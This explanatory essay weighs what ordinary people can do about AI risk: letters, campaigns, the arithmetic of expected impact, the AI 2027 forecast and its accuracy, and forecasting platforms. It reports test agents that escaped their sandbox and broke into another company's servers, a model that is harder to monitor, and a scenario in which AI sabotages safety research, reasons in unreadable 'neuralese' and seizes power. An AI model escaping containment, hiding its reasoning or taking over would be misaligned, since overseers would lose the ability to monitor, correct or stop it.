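# What people with little influence can do about AI risk, compared with commenting and predicting

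## The question and how to measure one person's effect

A small number of people make most of the decisions that shape advanced artificial intelligence (AI): executives and researchers at the companies that train the most capable models, officials in a few governments, and funders of outside research. A person with little influence is someone outside these groups who has no fortune and no large audience. Such a person can still vote, write to a legislator, march, give a little money, change jobs, or argue online about what AI will do next. It is much less clear which of these activities change how AI turns out, and whether commenting and predicting do.

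"AI risk" covers several dangers. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists three of them as distinct problems. Loss of control means AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Catastrophic misuse means people use AI to do harm on a very large scale, for instance by making a biological weapon. Extreme concentration of power means a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.

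By December 2026 these dangers had become a national political issue in the United States. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own) when the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 80,000 Hours says that there were more than a thousand agents and that nobody had told them to do it. It also reports that OpenAI says its latest model is noticeably harder to monitor than any earlier one. In September the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic publicly backed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models. Democrats then won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*,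 Wiblin also cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. President Trump opposes binding rules, however, and Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override his veto. The same month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

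### Advice for people who cannot change jobs

Early advice for people with little influence came mostly from internet forums. *How can average people contribute to AI safety* starts from a passage by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who imagined a near future in which most people are "acutely aware of AI but powerless". The post recommends learning the subject, talking to friends, commenting on forums where AI researchers read, running published safety tests on new models, giving $100 to a fund, joining a protest, and avoiding doing harm. Its author concedes that a few contributors probably account for most of the impact in a field like this, but argues that an average contribution could still be large in absolute terms. One reader objected to the advice about commenting, writing that the forum didn't need a run of comments from new users unless they had a specific reason to post. Similar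 lists also included making dated predictions and checking them later.

In September 2026, Scott Alexander was still unsure what to tell readers who were not company founders, mathematicians or AI staff. In *Open Thread 451* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he offers what he calls a "boring boilerplate list": writing to your representative, joining a group campaigning for a pause, signing up for a march on Washington, and giving money, especially to candidates and partisan organisations that cannot accept certain kinds of institutional funding.

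The fullest recent version is a list of seven projects that Wiblin published for 80,000 Hours on 25 November 2026. He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is moving dangerously fast, but that the issue has low salience, meaning it matters too little to them when they judge their governments. If it became the American government's top priority, he thinks, stopping a race to superintelligence would be fairly easy. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which are made in a handful of factories and kept in known buildings. He adds that politicians dread being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. He concludes that the most useful thing an ordinary person can do is help raise the issue's salience. He tells readers to speak candidly to friends and colleagues, to write to,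 call and visit their representatives, to rebut false claims in viral posts, and to post their real views on social media, where he believes bot farms are faking support for the AI race, though he does not know who pays for them.

Wiblin says that each person's effect is modest, but that the public's combined effect could be enormous and is probably larger than that of the AI companies. Three of the four projects just described are commentary, because they don't ask a particular official for a particular decision. To have an effect, conversations must change people's opinions, enough opinions must change to make the issue salient, and that salience must lead to a law. Any of these steps can fail. Wiblin bases the first step on the observation that people take cues from those they trust, but he gives no figure for how many minds a conversation changes.

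Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) instead advises people to live more or less as before. Mowshowitz thinks it very likely that AI built soon would destroy everything of value, but he still tells readers to save for retirement, have children and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. He argues that a normal future could still happen, and that people who have not prepared for one will suffer for it within a few years, well before the dates most forecasts give for disaster. Burning out would not help anyone either, and people who stay healthy and solvent can act if they later get a chance to help. He compares the situation to the threat of nuclear war, which he thinks should have changed the lives only of people whose actions could affect it. He does not object to people wanting to help, but he warns that they may fool themselves. He says that those who go to work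 in AI to make it safer end up, by default, making it more powerful.

The opposite advice also comes from 80,000 Hours. In *It's still up to us in 2027* (30 November 2026), Rodriguez says that she too would like a normal job with normal hours next year, and perhaps a second child. But she says she will not take that path because 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. The disagreement is partly about time and partly about how much difference one more person makes. Judging the second requires some measure of a person's effect.

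### The effect of one act

The usual measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Since nobody knows how AI will turn out, the comparison is between two sets of probabilities:

effect = Σ over outcomes of [P(outcome if you act) − P(outcome if you do not)] × value of the outcome

The probabilities in each set add up to one, so an act can make one outcome more likely only by making another less likely. With two outcomes, survival and extinction, the formula reduces to the shift in probability multiplied by the difference in value between them. An act that leaves every probability unchanged has zero effect, however much work went into it. The effect is also close to zero if someone else would have done the same thing nearly as well. Predictions and comments count only if they improve someone's decision. Decision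 theorists call this improvement the value of information.

Professional funders do the same calculation. Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, reproduces one by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, about the Jones Act, a century-old American law that restricts shipping between domestic ports. Matthews's colleagues require each dollar they spend to produce a thousand units of benefit, and by that standard they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repeal ten years early. This implies that early repeal is worth about 170 billion units. Economists can estimate that value from trade that does not happen today. The 1% is much harder to check, as is the probability in nearly every such calculation about politics.

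### One person's share of a joint effort

Letters, marches and votes work, if they work, because many people take part. Suppose that P(k) is the chance that a campaign succeeds with k participants. The k-th participant then adds P(k) − P(k − 1). When these additions are summed over all N participants, every term cancels except P(N) − P(0), which is the effect of the campaign as a whole. The average participant therefore adds

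[P(N) − P(0)] / N

or the total effect divided by the number of people who took part.

This average can also be a fair estimate for one person. Suppose a minister will act after receiving a certain number of letters. Nobody outside the ministry knows the number, which is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100,000. A campaign of 50,000 letters then has an even chance of success. Each letter has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being pivotal, meaning that the minister would not have acted without it. Dividing the campaign's one-half chance of success by its 50,000 letters gives the same figure.

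The estimate assumes that people don't know where the threshold is. In one case on Alexander's list, everyone knows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, will hold its march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up. If the count is clearly going to stop at 20,000, one more signature does nothing to bring the march about, so dividing the hoped-for effect by the number of signatures overstates what that signature does. If the count is near 99,999, one signature is worth far more than an equal share.

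The same difficulty can affect the safety of AI itself. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from October 2025, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, describes a view he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On that view, the chance of survival stays flat through many improvements, then jumps once safety work passes a critical level. Anyone who believes this and thinks the level is far away should expect almost no benefit from a small improvement. Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand the view and failed. His two examples from computer security show that the value of partial progress depends on the problem. If three of ten equally advanced AI companies make their models impossible to steal, the world gains very little, because a thief can go to the other seven. But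 protecting three companies' models from sabotage gives the world three reliable models where it might have had none.

Even if officials ignore small changes, one letter's expected effect can still equal the average effect per letter. If a legislator's office takes notice only of each full thousand letters, and the writer can't tell where the count stands, a letter has a 1-in-1,000 chance of completing a thousand and having the effect of all thousand letters. The average is no longer a good estimate if staff sort their mail only into "a few" and "a great many" and the total is sure to land well inside one of these groups, because one more letter would not move it into the other.

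In an example with invented figures, a campaign of 50,000 people raises the chance that a law passes by 2 percentage points. If the law passes, it cuts the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point.

- The campaign as a whole lowers the risk of extinction by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000.
- Each participant's share is 0.0002 / 50,000 = 0.000000004, or 4 in a billion.
- With 8 billion people alive, that share is worth 32 expected lives.

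"Expected" means an average over all the ways things could go. In nearly all of them the participant saves nobody, but in about one in 250 million they save everyone. The estimate assumes that the campaign can only help, and it leaves out future generations. Counting them would make it much larger.

### When an action may do harm

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action makes things better or worse. Suppose the campaign in the example is 60% likely to help and 40% likely to do equal harm, perhaps because the law is badly drafted and drives the work to a more reckless country. Each share is then worth 0.6 × 32 − 0.4 × 32 = 6.4 expected lives, a fifth of the earlier figure. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, each share is worth 0.64 expected lives.

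Some experienced people in the field think the odds are closer to even than that. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) reports that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, and says in a footnote that this is a paraphrase. He was rather gloomier in his interview with 80,000 Hours. When Wiblin asked whether someone could be 60% confident that a well-defined safety project does good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49, Karnofsky said they were "worse than 51/49" and expected further reflection to push them towards "50+ε%", where ε is a very small amount. But he was judging actions by their effect on the whole future, over billions of years. For effects of smaller scope, he agreed that 60 to 40 was more reasonable, and he still called AI safety a great cause to work in.

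His reasons apply even to work that looks harmless. Research on making AI systems obey might give people a false sense of security, draw effort away from a method that would have worked, or help a small group use those systems to seize power. In policy, reducing one danger can also increase another. Having fewer AI projects under tighter control may lower the risk of losing control of AI but concentrate power in fewer hands. Karnofsky thinks that almost anything that affects policy raises one of these two risks while lowering the other.

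Brinkman and colleagues' other case is the resignation of Jesse Clifton as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale ("s-risk"). In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Clifton wrote that he had become convinced "we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce s-risk, that is, about whether it does more good than harm. He thought the same was plausibly true of attempts to improve total welfare, but did not claim to have shown it. Other researchers on the centre's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but its board and the rest of its staff had not, and the centre carried on under new leaders. Clifton moved part of his time to grants for animal welfare, though he was not confident that this work avoided the same problem.

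If the odds are just above even, the formula still gives an action a small positive value. Someone who is clueless in Clifton's sense has no odds to put into the formula, so they must choose between two projects on some other basis.

People outside the field can also do harm. Karnofsky has heard many stories of people who did good safety work but antagonised someone who mattered. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (December 2026), by a writer at the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues, argues that supporters of regulation often weaken their case by describing AI as unstoppable, since something unstoppable cannot be regulated. If that is right, an alarmed post could do more harm than good even when every statement in it is true. Violence is the extreme case. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive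 in April 2026, police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the online chat of PauseAI, a protest group. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the group immediately condemned the attack, as did others in the field.

Such harm is hard for the people running a project to notice. A company that makes a bad product loses money, but a safety project that fails gets no comparable signal. Brinkman and colleagues use the term "hidden failure" for a project that has users, citations and funding but achieves nothing or makes matters worse. The number of people who read a post or joined a march also measures adoption, and is weak evidence of an effect on AI.

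Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that doubling all the work on AI safety would surely have better than 51 to 49 odds of helping. Karnofsky agreed, because when many people make separate choices that are each slightly more likely to help than to hurt, their errors partly cancel. This applies across many different projects, but everyone in a single campaign backs the same law, so if the law is a mistake, all 50,000 participants have made the same mistake.

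### Very small probabilities

Even if we know whether an action helps or harms, there are two objections to acting on a chance of 4 in a billion. The first is that someone who always multiplies probability by value can be led to do anything if the stakes are large enough. If a stranger threatens to cause a trillion deaths, and they think there is a one in a billion chance that the threat is real, they must give it as much weight as a thousand certain deaths. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The second is that nobody can tell a chance of 4 in a billion from one of 4 in a trillion, so the calculation may make guesswork look precise.

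The usual reply is that sensible people often act on very small probabilities. The chance that one vote decides a large election is tiny, but few people think it foolish to vote. People wear seat belts even though the chance that one saves a life on a short drive is well under one in a million. Aviation regulators expect designers to keep catastrophic failures of an aircraft system below roughly one per billion flight hours.

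The campaign also differs from the mugging in that each person's chance of making a difference is tiny only because a larger chance is divided among 50,000 participants. Together they have a 2% chance of changing a law, which isn't negligible, and they lose all of it if everyone stays home because a single share is too small to matter. The stranger's threat is equally improbable however many people take it seriously.

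The reply is weaker against the objection about knowledge. Road deaths and engine failures have long statistical records, while a campaign for an AI law happens once or a few times and human extinction has never happened. The seat belt example shows that a small chance can be worth acting on when its size is roughly known, but the only evidence on whether the campaign's 2 points are real is what particular forecasts, letters, protests and elections have done so far.

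## AI 2027: a published forecast that many people read

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post predicting how AI would develop each year through 2026. He expected companies to turn programs that predict text into chatbots, then have the chatbots write notes to themselves before answering, and then connect several of them into what he called "bureaucracies" and developers now call agents. He expected training runs to cost more than $100 million by 2023. He also expected the United States to restrict AI chip sales to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022.

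Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the post with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo also made some large mistakes. He thought AI propaganda would grow so much that liberals and conservatives would be using separate technology by 2026. He expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. He thought agents would come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. He told Collier that he got somewhat lucky with the exact years.

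The 2021 post gave dates, so readers could check it, and this helped Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, reports that OpenAI hired him for its policy team about a year later. Alexander implies that the post was the reason, which is plausible, but his evidence is that the hiring came after the post. Kokotajlo left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded a research group, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel. By the time the sequel came out, he had a good record and a public quarrel with a famous former employer, so it is hard to say how much of the later attention he owed to the 2021 post.

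### What the scenario predicted and how the group wrote it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they make its progress on algorithms 50% faster. China's government merges the country's AI research into one project in mid-2026 and steals an OpenBrain model in early 2027. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task.

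Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, AI systems come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humanity survives, although a small group may hold most of the power afterwards.

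Filan (2026) interviewed Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined full time in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks Alexander probably contributed a great deal to the project's success, though he spent much less time on it than the others.

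The group wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last. When they reached an ending, they threw the story away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote separate papers on computing power, timelines and the goals that AI systems might have. The story and these forecasts did not always match. During the project, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion (the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of happening) moved from 2027 to 2028, but the group kept the story in 2027, partly to avoid a lot of rewriting.

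### How accurate it has been

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated the real pace of change as a fraction of the pace in the story, and the overall figure was about 0.65. In the story, the explosive year begins 21 months after publication. At the observed pace, those 21 months would become about 32, so the events of that year would begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029.

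| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | by October |
| Leading American company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best SWE-bench score was 72% when they made the forecast. They expected it to rise 13 points, and it rose 2.5. The overall figure also depends on how they graded the predictions. They averaged the 15 numerical predictions by category because seven concern computing power. Averaging them individually would have given 75%. For the length of coding task that AI can handle, they got 1.04 against a typical run of their 2025 model and 0.66 against the graph they had published, which contained an error.

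The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research scored especially badly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, had since found that experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, so AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. In a reply to readers, it says this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. One of the graders gave a similar explanation in the comments on an outside review at Second Thoughts.

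By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own calculations. Progress may have sped up, but they had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and some of the old computing predictions. They admitted two clear failures. The biggest was predicting that more people would worry about AI, when a survey had shown no rise. The other was predicting that China would merge its AI projects, which it did not seem to have done.

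Outsiders have reached different verdicts from similar facts. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives a SWE-bench score of 82% at the end of September 2025 and calls it remarkably close to the 85% predicted for the summer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the best score at the end of the year at 80.9%, which is still below the mid-2025 prediction. Its review focused on a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, made forecasts for the same year. They expected 88% on SWE-bench, so AI 2027 was not alone in overshooting. However, Epoch wrote the review with the AI Futures Project, so it is not fully independent.

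The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) helped write the timelines paper behind *AI 2027*, but from the start it predicted that AI able to outperform the best programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the others on the project thought.

All of these checks cover the part of the scenario that was easiest to predict. *AI 2027* says that its forecast through 2026 rests mostly on extending existing trends and becomes much more uncertain after that. A good score for 2025 therefore makes a takeover by 2030 only slightly more believable.

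### From readers to decisions

The forecast can affect how AI turns out only if someone reads it, changes their mind and then decides something differently. The evidence for the first step is good. Lifland told Filan that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander on his podcast when the scenario came out. Twelve days after publication, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, noted that the scenario had already drawn a lot of attention. Interviews and videos also reach people who would never finish a long web page. But a view count only measures how many people started watching, and nobody has surveyed what they did next.

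Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read AI 2027. This strongly suggests that the forecast reached someone with power, but it is only weak evidence that the forecast changed anything. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance didn't dismiss the idea, but said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. That worry is a large part of the forecast's plot, but it was also already common in Washington.

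Lifland says that people are now entering AI safety because of *AI 2027*, though he gives no numbers. He thinks they probably understand the danger more clearly than if they had come some other way. Some of them might well have entered the field without the scenario, in which case its only effect on them was the clearer understanding.

The evidence on policy is weaker still. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, claims that many of AI 2027's talking points spread to Washington, but he names no decision that resulted. One reader of the February grading asked who both listens to the group and has the power to do what it recommends. When asked what evidence would help, the reader suggested a public statement by a politician or an AI company that they were considering the group's proposals.

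Kokotajlo later testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project. Testifying gave him access to lawmakers that most forecasters never get, but a hearing doesn't change the law by itself. The group also published "How to pace the US frontier" in August, a month before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed "pacing the frontier". The similar wording might mean that the companies were paying attention to the group, but they also had a strong reason of their own after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

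### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose a respected forecaster says there is a 20% chance of a disaster next year. Alarmed officials take precautions, and the risk falls to 8%. The forecast is self-defeating, meaning that people's response to it makes the predicted outcome less likely. In 100 such cases, we should expect 8 disasters instead of 20. Anyone who checks the record later will conclude that the forecaster overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5.

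A standard scoring rule makes the same mistake. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. With the real risk at 8%, the forecast of 20% has an expected score of

0.08 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.92 × (0 − 0.20)² = 0.088

while a forecast of 8% would get about 0.074. The forecaster who prevented 12 disasters comes out worse than someone who quietly wrote down 8% and told nobody.

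Publishing 8% would not have been accurate either, because a lower figure causes less alarm. If the risk starts at 20% and each percentage point in the published figure leads to precautions that lower it by 0.6 points, publishing 20% brings the risk down to 8%, but publishing 8% brings it down only to 15.2%. Only a forecast of 12.5% comes true, because it lowers the risk by 7.5 points. A reader commenting on Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that such a figure always exists if the risk changes smoothly with the forecast. But in this example, publishing that figure leaves the risk 4.5 points higher than publishing the inaccurate 20% does.

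This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. By the same arithmetic, a published 30% would cut the risk to 2%. Exaggeration stops working once officials notice it, and after that they may ignore honest warnings too. Unfolding Atlas recommends conditional forecasts instead, such as 20% if nobody acts and 8% if officials take precautions. Both can be true, and officials can compare them to see how much the precautions would reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project moved in this direction in August 2026, when it said that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments do slow AI down, though, nobody will be able to check those dates directly.

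A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. For example, two governments might each start a crash programme only if they thought the other probably would. If each puts the chance at 30%, neither starts. If a famous forecaster then says 70% and both governments believe it, both start, and the forecast appears to have been right.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they hope their story does not come true. In a post about *AI 2027*, Alexander described one way the story might keep itself from coming true. In the racing story, the company lets its AI think in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in words. He hoped that real researchers facing the same choice would remember that this decision had doomed humanity in the story. If they do, and choose differently, the forecast will be wrong on that point and will have done some good.

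Not every miss can be excused this way, though. For example, nobody kept coding test scores low because of *AI 2027*. A failed prediction of disaster is evidence of success only if someone can show that a person acted on it and that the action made the disaster less likely.

### What the critics say

Marcus calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thinks events could go as it describes, but that it is far more likely they won't. He is right about any story this detailed, because ten steps that are each 80% likely given the ones before have only about an 11% chance of all happening. Lifland agrees that most of the details are unlikely, and recalls that the group put the chance of the AI having the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

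Kokotajlo defends writing a full story as a way to find out which ideas are coherent. A writer may find that a future that sounded absurd follows from ordinary steps, or that a plausible one has flaws nobody can fix. He recommends using stories alongside ordinary forecasting. This seems a fair reply as long as readers remember which parts are guesses. Lifland believes the title led many people to focus on the date, more than the group had expected.

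The date caused the most trouble in the White House. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, had moved from 2028 to around 2030. Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt misled. On 22 November 2025 the group added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians had been somewhat later. For example, if someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030 because that is when the total chance first passes 50%.

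The group had not hidden this. Alexander's April 2025 announcement was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But a busy official is likely to remember the title, and a forecaster who wants officials to listen next time has to plan for that. Krishnan's anger, if Marcus describes it correctly, is also a sign that somebody in the White House had taken the date seriously. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August 2026, after it had already annoyed the White House once.

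Marcus also thinks the scenario helps the companies it warns about. He considers it practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise enormous sums if investors believe AGI is close. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that they don't want to hype AI but find it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence will arrive soon. A sincere warning can still attract investors, though Marcus hasn't shown that anyone invested because of this one.

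A more serious worry is that the story could intensify the race with China. In the story, China steals the model and closes the gap, so a reader who skips the lesson about safety could easily conclude that America must go faster. By the group's own grading, the chapter in which China's government commits fully to the race is also one of its clearest misses. The story could make one official more willing to pause and another less willing, and there is no good evidence about which happened more often.

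In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, objects to stories that make people feel the future simply happens to them. The outcome in *AI 2027* depends on a single vote by a committee of ten, and almost none of its readers could ever sit on such a committee. She says a friend who works in AI safety found it depressing. Huang wanted *AI 2027* to show where people could still change the course of events.

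According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the group did not expect to influence events much, and that recommendations would make more sense once people understood where things were heading. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to intervene privately. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence and should have published the recommendations with the story. Lifland wrote a post on what readers could do, but the group's full plan, "AI 2040: Plan A", came out in July 2026, fifteen months after the story. Most of the attention had come at the beginning, when readers had a frightening story and little they could do about it.

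### What someone else could copy

Much of this is out of reach for a person with little influence. Three people worked on the scenario full time for about nine months, one of them had worked at OpenAI, and a blogger with a very large readership rewrote it. Even the 2021 post is a misleading example to follow, since we hear about it only because it came true. If 1,000 people each publish a story with a 1% chance of matching events by luck, about ten of them will look like skilled forecasters five years later, and hardly anyone will read the other 990 stories.

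Still, anyone can publish predictions with dates and numbers, leave them up, and score them publicly, including the failures. This takes few resources, and over several years it gives strangers a reason to listen. But it has no effect on AI until one of those strangers is a decision-maker, and funders disagree about how useful even professional forecasting is.

Correcting a forecast that already has an audience is quicker. The blogger titotal published a long critique of the group's timelines model. Lifland rejected its view that such work has little value, but he accepted some of its technical points, and the group changed the model. Peter Johnson had earlier pointed out other problems without writing a long post. Both helped correct the group's forecasts. A vice president has read the group's work, and a Senate subcommittee has heard from the group.

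There seems to be room for more of this. The group offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones came in. He advises beginners to start by responding to someone else's work, as he did when he reviewed a book and a report on AI risk. He wants people to pick the number in the group's model that they think is most wrong and explain why. He also wants someone to measure how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, because his forecast of how quickly AI could improve itself depends heavily on this ability and almost nobody has published research on it.

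## Forecasting platforms and tournaments: what one more forecaster adds

A scenario like *AI 2027* takes months to write, but anyone can make a forecast on a website in a few minutes. Metaculus posts questions about future events, and its users give each one a probability, which they can revise until the question closes. Manifold is a play-money market where users buy "yes" or "no" shares in an event, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Kalshi and Polymarket work much the same way with real money.

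People can also enter forecasting tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus, reports that 1,130 people entered the Cup in spring 2026, but only 54 answered more than three-quarters of the questions. One question in the summer Cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of people entered and shared $5,000 in proportion to their points; nearly all of them took part as a hobby.

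The scoring rule in the previous section, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, is the Brier score. Forecasters average it over many questions. Suppose someone gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first happens. Their score is

[(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.6)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.163

That beats the 0.25 someone gets by always saying 50%. The scoring rule rewards honesty, because a person who thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used tournaments scored this way to find "superforecasters", a small group of exceptionally accurate people.

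### What the 101st forecaster adds

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them, so that some people's errors cancel other people's. How much one more person helps depends on how many there are already and how similar their errors are. Suppose n people each make an error with variance σ² (the average squared size of the error), and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is usually above zero because people read the same news and make the same mistakes. The variance of the sum of their errors is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances:

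nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is this figure divided by n²:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as people join. With ρ = 0.3, the results are:

| Number of forecasters | Error variance of their average, compared with one person's | Reduction from adding one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 35% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 30.7% | 0.02% |

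Even a million forecasters would not get the variance below 30%, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Real crowds seem to behave similarly. A researcher who uses forecasts in economics, replying to the 2026 post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, says that five people already give much of the benefit. In the researcher's own data, averaging cut the squared error by about 60%, which is what the formula gives for seven people.

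The formula also assumes that everyone forecasts equally well, but a newcomer who is worse than the existing crowd can make the crowd's forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters at Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

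Markets are hard to improve for a similar reason. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasters, shows them the current market price on some questions before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably beat it.

One person can still lower the variance by much more than 0.02%. Suppose the 101st forecaster has found a source nobody else has used, so their error is uncorrelated with the others'. Adding them to the average lowers the variance by 1.9%, more than 80 times as much as before. Giving them nearly a quarter of the weight would lower it by nearly a quarter. The people running a site rarely know to do that, but the newcomer can post the source and explain why it matters, so that the other hundred can correct the mistake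 they all share.

A written argument can do this even without a forecast attached. The blogger titotal, whose critique led the AI 2027 group to change its model, also discussed a flawed survey question with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that Tetlock co-founded. The question involved predicting other people's judgements, and its framing made the answers misleading. According to a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI then revised its report.

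One more forecaster can also help by answering neglected questions. One person in the funding dispute wanted answers to most of the questions they had posted on Metaculus, but usually got too few forecasts to change their mind. If such a question has only one forecaster, a second could cut the error variance by a third.

### Competition from AI forecasters

An official who wants a forecast can now get one from a program instead of a crowd. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a program made by the company FutureSearch whether Americans would get half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Five minutes later it gave him a 7% chance and a page of reasons, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds. Such forecasts are also cheap. The makers of the fifteen best bots in one 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question, according to *AI Forecasting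 in 2026*.

People disagree about whether these programs now match the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that they probably did, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that FRI compared new programs' forecasts with those superforecasters had made in July 2024, largely working alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Wilson's comparison gave both sides new questions and found no significant difference between the teams, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time.

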